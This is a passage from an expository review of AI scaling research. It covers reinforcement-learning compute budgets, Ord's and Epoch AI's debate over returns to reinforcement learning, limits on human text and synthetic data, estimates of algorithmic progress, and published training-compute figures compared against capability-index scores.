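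In the same experiments, training on maths always improved maths, but its effect on other subjects depended on the model, so a rising maths curve is not by itself evidence of progress toward general AI. After training on identical data, the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma moved in opposite directions on many of the other tests. An analysis of Qwen's solutions found that it used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question after training, down from 3.24. Concentrating on strategies that work for maths can help or hurt performance on another task, depending on what that task requires.

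### Dividing a budget among problems, attempts and updates

Most of the compute in these experiments goes into writing attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how to divide a fixed number of attempts:

total attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

Suppose a developer has a budget of one million attempts and uses 32 problems per update. If the model attempts each problem 8 times, the budget allows about 3,900 updates. With 512 attempts at each problem, it allows only 61 updates, but each is based on a better estimate of how to change the model.

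They tested such divisions with about 120,000 GPU hours, on three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. All the training used maths problems with a pass/fail reward. For the main experiments, they sorted the problems by how often one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could already solve them. It solved the easy ones 30% to 60% of the time and the hard ones in at most one of 16 attempts.

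As the computing budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. On easy problems it levelled off at around 512, and trying up to 2,048 brought no further improvement. On hard problems it levelled off earlier, because extra attempts often went to problems that the model still couldn't solve. More attempts made the model more consistent on easy problems and helped it solve more of the hard ones at least once. The number of problems per update mattered much less, as long as training stayed stable.

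The supply of problems with known answers limited how much compute was useful. With 6,000 easy problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem. With only 500 problems, performance peaked at 256 attempts, and 512 made the model overfit, which lowered its score on new problems. In some fields a program can generate problems with known answers, as in the *Absolute Zero* experiment with code, but in others people have to write them.

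Pre-training the starting model also takes compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies the trade-off between pre-training and reinforcement learning in chess, with models that learn first from records of human play and then from rewards. More pre-training kept raising the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed, so compute used on human data remained useful in this setting even when reinforcement learning followed. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) also counts the compute used to judge attempts, since a learned judge can score the steps of an attempt but makes each attempt require more compute.

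### Game-playing agents

All the language models above learned from human text before they learned from rewards. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied small networks at Google DeepMind that learned without human text. The networks played Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels automatically, and learned with a standard algorithm called A2C.

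Raw game scores rose too unevenly to forecast, so the researchers used Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Two agents played the same levels separately, and the one with the higher score on a level won it. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. At that rate, an agent beats one trained with a tenth as much compute on roughly 80% of levels.

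They fitted this rule to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP, then trained two agents with 100 times as much compute. Both ended up about 80 points below the forecast, at the level the rule predicts for slightly less than half their compute. That is fairly accurate for a 100-fold extrapolation. The Craftax agent also set a record of 54.0%, up from 20.6%, though it trained on 135 billion frames of the game and the previous record holder trained on 4 billion.

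These agents improved steadily with compute and without human examples, but even the largest runs used only about 1/31,000 of GPT-3's training compute. The trend is also steady partly because performance was measured by Elo rating, which shows only that one agent beats another and, unlike a pass rate, has no maximum.

Craftax also produced an exception. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were switching from fighting enemies to finding the way into a dungeon, which earned more reward. This switch didn't require a larger network, so the smaller network gained from seeing more of the game for the same compute. Because the pattern depended on how the game gives rewards, the researchers doubt that one scaling law will apply to every task.

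### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

None of these experiments shows how reinforcement learning scales at the largest companies. OpenAI has published a few charts, and Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses them to estimate this.

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it showed two charts of accuracy on AIME math problems. In one, accuracy rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning. In the other, it rises with the compute the model uses when answering, mostly to write longer reasoning. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each axis appears to cover a factor of about 100. A later chart shows the training of o1 and its successor o3 as compute increases by a factor of about 10,000.

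Ord compared how much compute it would take to go from 20% to 80% accuracy. If accuracy rises by *s* points for every tenfold increase, the required factor is 10^(60/*s*). His readings of the charts give:

| What increases | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase | Compute needed for 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at use, o1 (100 times) | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 times |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 (100 times) | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | About 4,300 times |
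| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 (10,000 times) | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | About 7,400 times |

Ord takes the slope for training to be half the slope for use, which gives 10,000 times. The difference between 4,300 and 10,000 is within the error of reading a chart by eye. Either figure supports his main point that a gain requiring 100 times more compute when the model is used requires thousands of times more in reinforcement learning.

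Ord checked this rule against later models. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. This fits the rule, since 3 is roughly the square root of 10. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3, but OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received. Ord infers another factor of ten partly because it would fit the pattern, so this case is weak evidence for the rule.

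If Ord is right, further gains from reinforcement learning will become very expensive. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Drawing on other estimates, Ord estimates that a similar gain would take about 1,000 times more compute when the model is used, and therefore about 1,000,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. Early increases were cheap because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of the training budget. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times more expensive overall, and further increases raise the total cost by nearly as much as they raise the amount of reinforcement learning. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5.

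Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to reason longer. If so, much of the extra computing is needed again every time someone uses the model. He links the poor returns to how little information a reward contains, though he acknowledges that reinforcement learning can take a system beyond the human level.

### Epoch AI's reply, and what would settle the matter

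In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI agreed that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer outputs, and that for tasks a model can already solve, adding compute when running the model is often cheaper. It added that reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks they previously could not do with any amount of compute at that stage.

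Epoch AI's main objection to Ord's estimate is that the evidence is thin. The estimate rests on a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. Epoch AI also thinks that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3, mostly through better and more varied training tasks, because OpenAI had little reason to economise while this stage cost so little. It cites the finished recipe of Khatri and colleagues, which improved more than twice as steeply with compute as a GRPO recipe, although at much lower compute than OpenAI used.

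In Ord's calculation, a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute means that going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much. Doubling the slope to 30 points would reduce that to 100 times, which would remove the whole gap between training and use. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its slope has changed that much.

Epoch AI also disputed how long models would stay expensive to use. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in eight months. This makes Ord's conclusion about the cost of use less worrying, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself gives better returns.

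The other experiments support parts of both positions. Khatri and colleagues found that returns vary greatly with the training recipe, as Epoch AI argues, so a slope from 2024 is a poor guide to later models. They also found that allowing longer attempts raised the performance ceiling, which fits Ord's view that the gains come with longer reasoning. Their largest run levelled off, which is worse for further scaling than Ord's straight line.

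None of these experiments measures the ratio that Ord and Epoch AI disagree about. The curve for the 100,000-hour run is based on data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, a factor of only about 33 in compute. The game experiments cover a much wider range of compute but involve no reasoning in text. A direct test would train one language model over a factor of 10,000 in reinforcement learning compute, save copies along the way, and test each copy with several limits on how much it may write. Repeating the test with a newer recipe would show how much of the 10,000 is due to reinforcement learning itself and how much to the way OpenAI did it in 2024.

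## Experiments on trading computing power against data and better methods

Language models still need human text for pre-training. Developers can buy far more computing power every year, but people write new text slowly. If text runs short, developers can use extra computing power to get models to learn more from the same text, or look for methods that need less text and less computing power.

### How much human text there is

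Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated for Epoch AI that the stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They excluded low-quality text and allowed for using good text several times. They expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The date when the stock of text runs out depends on how developers spend their compute. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla formula recommends, the stock is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which was expected in 2028. If developers save on running costs by training smaller models on more text, with 5 times as many tokens per parameter, the stock lasts until 2027. At 100 times the recommended ratio, it would have lasted only until 2025. Meta trained Llama 3-70B at 10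 times the ratio.

These dates revise the same group's 2022 prediction that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, which made the group's estimate of the amount of good text five times larger. Other work showed that models can train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of 2 to 5. These findings, rather than any newly written text, moved the predicted date back by about four years.

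Villalobos and colleagues expected progress to continue after the text runs out, because larger models trained on the same text could bring gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute before levelling off. By contrast, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data is "the true limiting factor", because web text grows roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially. That conclusion holds only if compute is a poor substitute for text, which researchers can test.

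### Using the same text again

The simplest substitute for new text is to repeat old text. In a large set of controlled experiments, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023) found that repetition helps, but each further pass over the text helps less. Their formula implies that extra passes never do harm.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that better training methods can make extra compute useful when data is limited. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With the standard recipe, extra compute eventually stopped helping. A model with 300 million parameters got worse after too many passes over the text because it was fitting accidental details. Making the model bigger soon stopped helping too, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one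 with 600 million.

Two old techniques made it useful again. Weight decay pulls parameters toward zero during training, which discourages a model from memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, every increase in size helped, and the loss followed

*L* = 0.05/*N*^1.02 + 3.43

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Even an infinitely large model would therefore have a loss of 3.43. The second technique was to train several models on the same text from different random starting points and average their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters already did better than 3.43.

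| Method | Text needed, compared with the standard recipe |
|---|---|
| One model of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay (measured) | 2.09 times less |
| One infinitely large model (extrapolated) | 2.29 times less |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters (measured) | 3.75 times less |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models (extrapolated) | 5.17 times less |

Saving data this way takes a great deal of computing. Training requires about six operations per parameter per token, so five models of 1.4 billion parameters, making about 16 passes each, take roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 11,000 times the 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP needed for a single pass with a model of the size that Chinchilla recommends for this much text. Part of the five models' compute goes into matching the standard recipe in the comparison, which also used much larger models than Chinchilla recommends. Running the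 trained system need not take as much computing, because a single model of 300 million parameters, trained to imitate eight models of that size, kept 83% of the improvement.

Needing 3.75 times less text would postpone a shortage by about two years. Kim and colleagues put the growth of pre-training compute at a factor of four per year, and the amount of text in a balanced run grows with the square root of compute, so the demand for text doubles every year. Their experiments went up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the full stock of text is nearly 200,000 times larger, so the two-year estimate depends on a very long extrapolation.

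Specialised text gave a bigger saving in data. The researchers continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. Eight such models combined averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, while one model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection averaged 39.2%. Combining models accounts for only part of this result, because smaller batches and repeated text had already raised a single model's average from 30.6% to 35.8%. The model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use either of those changes.

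The results may also depend on the type of model. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of lecture slides, reports, based on practitioners' experience, that more than about two passes over the data are especially harmful for mixture-of-experts models. These models, which include DeepSeek-V3, use only some of their parameters for each token.

### Text written by machines

A developer can also have a model write more training text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) started from the same amount of human text, 200 million tokens in 164,000 documents. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article, and a new model with 300 million parameters trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites. With the rewrites, its loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41. Without them, it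 would have needed 1.48 times as much human text to reach the same loss.

The gain levelled off at around 32 rewrites, which together are about 18 times as long as the original. Arranging the text differently helped more. Putting all the rewrites of a document in a row, followed by the original, raised the factor to 1.64. It reached 1.80 when Llama instead inserted passages into the original to explain how each part leads to the next.

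Llama had learned from far more than 200 million tokens of human text, and some of that knowledge may have reached the new model through the rewrites. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, partly because more capable students benefited more. In a cleaner test from their 2025 paper, which used no outside knowledge, a model with 300 million parameters produced text without any prompt, and a fresh model of the same size trained on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The student did better than its teacher and about as well as the predicted limit for a single infinitely large model. Including the original text was essential, since earlier researchers had found that training on a model's own output can make later models worse.

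Researchers now also produce such text in bulk. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares prompts, writing models and source texts, and uses the best combination to make FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion tokens rewritten from web pages. Rewriting can help a model learn more from a page, but it cannot add facts that are in neither the page nor the writing model. These experiments weaken the broad claim about human supervision but do not refute it, because developers can use less human writing but still need some.

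### How to measure better methods

Better methods can reduce the need for compute as well as for text. The usual measure compares the compute that an old and a new method need for the same score:

efficiency gain = compute with the old method / compute with the new method

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 a network needed 44 times less compute than in 2012 to match AlexNet, a gain of about 1.7 times per year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that the estimated pace can vary by a factor of about ten depending on how hard the target is. Progress looks small when the target is easy, because old methods can reach it with a modest amount of extra compute, but it can look enormous when the target is almost out of reach for the old method.

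For language models, the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared hundreds of published models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale before estimating progress. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). That paper looks at how fast compute requirements fall for a level of performance that has already been achieved.

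| Estimate | Coverage | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | Mostly pre-training | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, median | Includes post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 | |
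| MIRI, weighted average | Includes post-training, 2023–2025 | 60 | |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and stages of training. Some of the gain also comes from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, which was distilled from BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so the implied gain of more than 30 times is overstated.

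Another problem is that the calculations often depend on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell that fast every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Anson Ho gives this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026. He also criticises his own earlier statistical model, which assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to one critic, dropping that assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

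Estimates that agree can also mislead, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of a 3- to 4-fold improvement per year and points out that two are about training a model and the third is about running one.

Ho's best guess is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Over three years, that interval compounds to a factor of between 8 and 125,000, which is too wide a range to tell whether methods or compute have contributed more.

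### How much of the gain is better data

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with a factor of 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one.

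These gains would multiply to 44 times. But changing both at once gave a gain of 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over six years. The gains therefore seem to overlap considerably, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent.

The newer text came mostly from larger collections of web pages and better filtering, for example by a classifier trained to predict which pages improve a model. It did not contain more labels. Patel and Han note that such filtering draws on a finite stock of text, and they suspect that it matters less for large models, which have room for mediocre text. They think better recipes helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which a comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot show.

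### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the gain in pre-training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which Ho and colleagues had found to be about 22,000-fold. They mainly used ablation, putting an old component back into a modern model and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

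Most of the components made little difference. At small scale, all the tested changes together gave a gain of 7.9 times, while multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7. The changes included the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, such as better text, the total gain stayed below 100 times.

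They then trained each design at several sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to *C*^−α for an LSTM and *C*^−β for a Transformer, with β larger than α. To match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(β/α). The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two:

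gain ∝ *C*^(β/α) / *C* = *C*^(β/α − 1)

The gain keeps growing with compute because β/α is greater than 1. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9 at a loss target that small models could reach and 29 at a harder one.

In an extrapolation to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the figure used for a typical notable model in 2023, the move to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and the amount of training text adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6. The total is about 3,360, and the first two factors make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

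The other changes examined hardly affected how performance scales. On this account, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas comes from two old ones, whose benefits grow as developers buy more compute.

However, the 2023 figure relies on a very long extrapolation. Discussing an earlier version of the paper, Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is for a scale more than 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. Ho and colleagues had looked for changes in the scaling exponents across published models and judged them negligible, but such an effect is easy to miss when the models vary so much.

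### What this means for a laboratory with small machines

Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at about 20 for a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Drawing a straight line on logarithmic axes between that figure and 3,360 gives rough values for the sizes in between:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from better methods since 2012 |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 20 times |
| 10¹⁸ | About 110 times |
| 10²⁰ | About 570 times |
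| 1.3 × 10²² | 3,360 times |

A current data-centre GPU can perform 10²⁰ FLOP in about three days. A laboratory that trains at this scale uses 130 times less compute than the 2023 run in the last row. It also gains about six times less from better methods, so its overall disadvantage is about 770 times. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods contributed less than hardware, which improves by a factor of about 32 in a decade of Moore's law.

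A small laboratory can still copy the Transformer from published papers, but it will have more trouble discovering the next design of that kind. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some methods that help at large scale barely help at small scale, or even make results worse. A researcher with one GPU would reasonably discard such a method. That researcher could also make the opposite mistake, because many ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones.

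If the value of a method depends on compute, then whether methods or compute limit progress more depends on how much compute the developer already has. A freeze in compute would also slow the measured progress of methods, but probably not stop it. Ho observes that models improved in the year before his essay although training compute grew little. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

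### The Tiny Recursive Model

Some very small models appear to contradict all this. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), built at Samsung. It has 7 million parameters in only two layers and solves a puzzle by revising its answer repeatedly:

1. The network receives the puzzle, its current answer and a set of working notes, all as lists of numbers.
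2. It updates the notes six times and then uses them to revise the answer.
3. It does this three times in a row. During training, a program then compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the parameters.
4. The next step starts from the revised answer and notes, for up to 16 steps.

Each step is equivalent to passing through 42 layers, so the design uses repeated computation in place of parameters. In ARC-AGI, a solver must work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

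| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, standard version | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM, simplified version | 5 or 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Grok-4-thinking | 1.7 trillion | not given | not given | 66.7 | 16.0 |

Training for Sudoku took less than 36 hours on one GPU, and training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four GPUs, so neither needed a large computer. Labels weren't scarce either. For Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau shuffled each of 1,000 solved puzzles 1,000 times without breaking the rules, which produced about a million examples with known answers.

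TRM was trained by supervised learning on puzzles alone, with a separate training run for each kind of puzzle. The version that does best on Sudoku solves none of the mazes. DeepSeek-R1 had no special training for these puzzles, but it can write an essay or correct a program, which TRM cannot do.

The model's small size was a response to scarce data. With four layers instead of two, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 79.5%, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to overfitting. More parameters would probably help if there were more to learn. Schulman cites an estimated capacity of 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 7 million parameters hold less than 2 megabytes, which is plenty for the regularities of Sudoku but very little for general knowledge.

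Later work has not shown that the result carries over to general tasks. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) raises the maze score to 87.1% with another network of 7 million parameters, and tests other versions on Sudoku and logic riddles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) again aims to simplify the same kind of puzzle-solver. On ARC-AGI, large models have moved well ahead. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), which proposes an improved recursive model, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 75.0% on the first version and 31.1% on the second, far above any recursive model. It concludes that this kind of reasoning still benefits from scale. A fairer test of the small design would train one recursive network on many unrelated tasks, then test it on a new one without further training.

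## Records of training runs, spending and measured progress

The largest developers publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders reconstruct the record from company statements, chip counts and investor documents. The results are less precise than those of a controlled experiment, but they describe the leading models themselves. They also cover 2024, when developers began putting much more compute into reinforcement learning, so we can compare progress before and after that change.

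### Training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-5

If a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training text, anyone can estimate the compute. For DeepSeek-V3, the usual six operations per parameter per token give 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for pre-training. When developers don't publish these figures, researchers multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed that chips reach in practice. Epoch AI has also inferred the compute of some models from their benchmark scores. Those estimates can't help show whether compute limits progress, because they depend on an assumed relation between compute and scores.

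The table compares compute with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A score has meaning only in comparison with other scores, and a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
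| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Roughly 2 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
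| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.1 |

The GPT-4.5 figure is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Taking the middle of both ranges and assuming the chips ran at 30% of their top speed gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5's figure is also uncertain, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Across these models, compute predicts the score poorly. Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, score less than a point apart, although Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune harder for benchmarks, which may explain part of this. Distillation may also contribute, because the larger model's compute isn't counted. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite a disclosure by Anthropic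 that MiniMax, another Chinese company, had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had.

Much less is on record for 2026. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of that September. Epoch AI published index scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 without compute estimates, so the comparison stops in 2025.

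### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training if compute had kept growing about 100-fold per generation. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and it scored 12 points higher.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the difference to post-training having become the cheaper way to improve a model. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Developers then found methods for training models to reason, and with these methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. At a ratio of 100 to 1, tripling pre-training compute roughly triples the cost of a run, while tripling post-training compute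 adds 2%.

Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. For illustration, a model's pre-training would cost $20 million instead of $200 million, while its post-training would still cost $2 million. The factor of ten comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the high-quality post-training data. Competitors were also pressing it. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he thought OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster. If this account is right, more chips for the final run would not have been enough to give OpenAI a better model that summer, because it also needed training tasks, which people had to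 design.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months, after which further increases are expensive, as in Ord's calculation. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5, unless text or RL environments ran short. Outsiders cannot check this prediction because OpenAI has given no compute figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

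OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5's smaller final training run doesn't mean that the company needed less computing power overall.

### How much of the compute goes to reinforcement learning

DeepSeek has been the most open about how much compute it uses after pre-training. It reported 2.664 million GPU hours of pre-training for V3 and 0.1 million hours for all later training, less than 4% as much. Epoch AI estimates that turning V3 into R1 added 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 18% of V3's total. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek said its post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training.

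xAI went much further with Grok 4. A slide at the launch implied that the company had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Epoch AI does not take the slide entirely at face value. It puts the share somewhere between 10% of pre-training, its estimate for OpenAI's o3, and the 100% on the slide. That makes Grok 4's total between 1.1 and 1.8 times that of Grok 3.

Reinforcement learning's share of FLOP understates its share of the cost. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their top speed in pre-training but much more slowly in reinforcement learning, where most of the time goes to generating attempts. Their estimate for reinforcement learning is 5% to 20% in the article's main text and 1% to 10% in its appendix. At the middle of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning costs two to seven times as much as one in pre-training. If xAI did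 split its FLOP evenly between the two, it spent most of the money on reinforcement learning.

### Releases that share a base model

Two models with the same base model and different post-training come close to a natural experiment, because the pre-training text and compute are the same for both. Developers seldom confirm that models share a base, so the evidence varies:

| Models | Reason to think they share a base | Extra training compute | Index |
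|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | DeepSeek says so | 18% | 133.1 to 139.7 |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | xAI's launch slide implies it | About 10% to 80% | 139.1 to 146.9 |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | Epoch AI assumes it | 1% to 100% | 140.6 to 146.1 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Epoch AI presumes it | 1% to 30% | 129.4 to 142.7 |

The best-documented pair is DeepSeek's V3 and R1. R1 came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher, with a change of method and 18% more compute. Meta gained less from a nearly sixfold increase in size. Its Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored only 3.5 points higher than the version with 70 billion.

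Some of the gain comes from the extra compute R1 uses when answering, since it writes thousands of tokens of reasoning first. In March 2025, DeepSeek released a new version of V3 that answers without R1's long reasoning. It scored 137.1, 4.0 points above the original. So better post-training can produce a good part of the improvement without long reasoning, although DeepSeek may have used R1's answers or methods in that training. In July 2025, the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 144.8, and the version that answers directly scored 139.0.

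These pairs show that in 2024 and 2025, developers could make large gains without a larger pre-training run or more human text. They can't show how much progress a developer can get from one base model, and models with different names aren't always trained separately. For example, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards for public use.

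### The capability index before and after 2024

The best score on the index began to rise faster in 2024, as would be expected if the change of method mattered for the whole field. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is nearly 90% faster. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. In resampled data, the bent line beat a straight one 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the criterion.

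The date of the bend is some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning caused it. The 90% interval for the bend ends on 19 August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September.

One possible reason is that the fitting method forces the two parts of the line to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, the fitted line has to start rising faster before the jump. A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, avoids this by fitting separate lines for reasoning models, which gain 14 points a year, and non-reasoning models, which gain 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models is already 4.7 points higher. Extended backward, it crosses the other line about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A jump in September could therefore appear as a bend in April.

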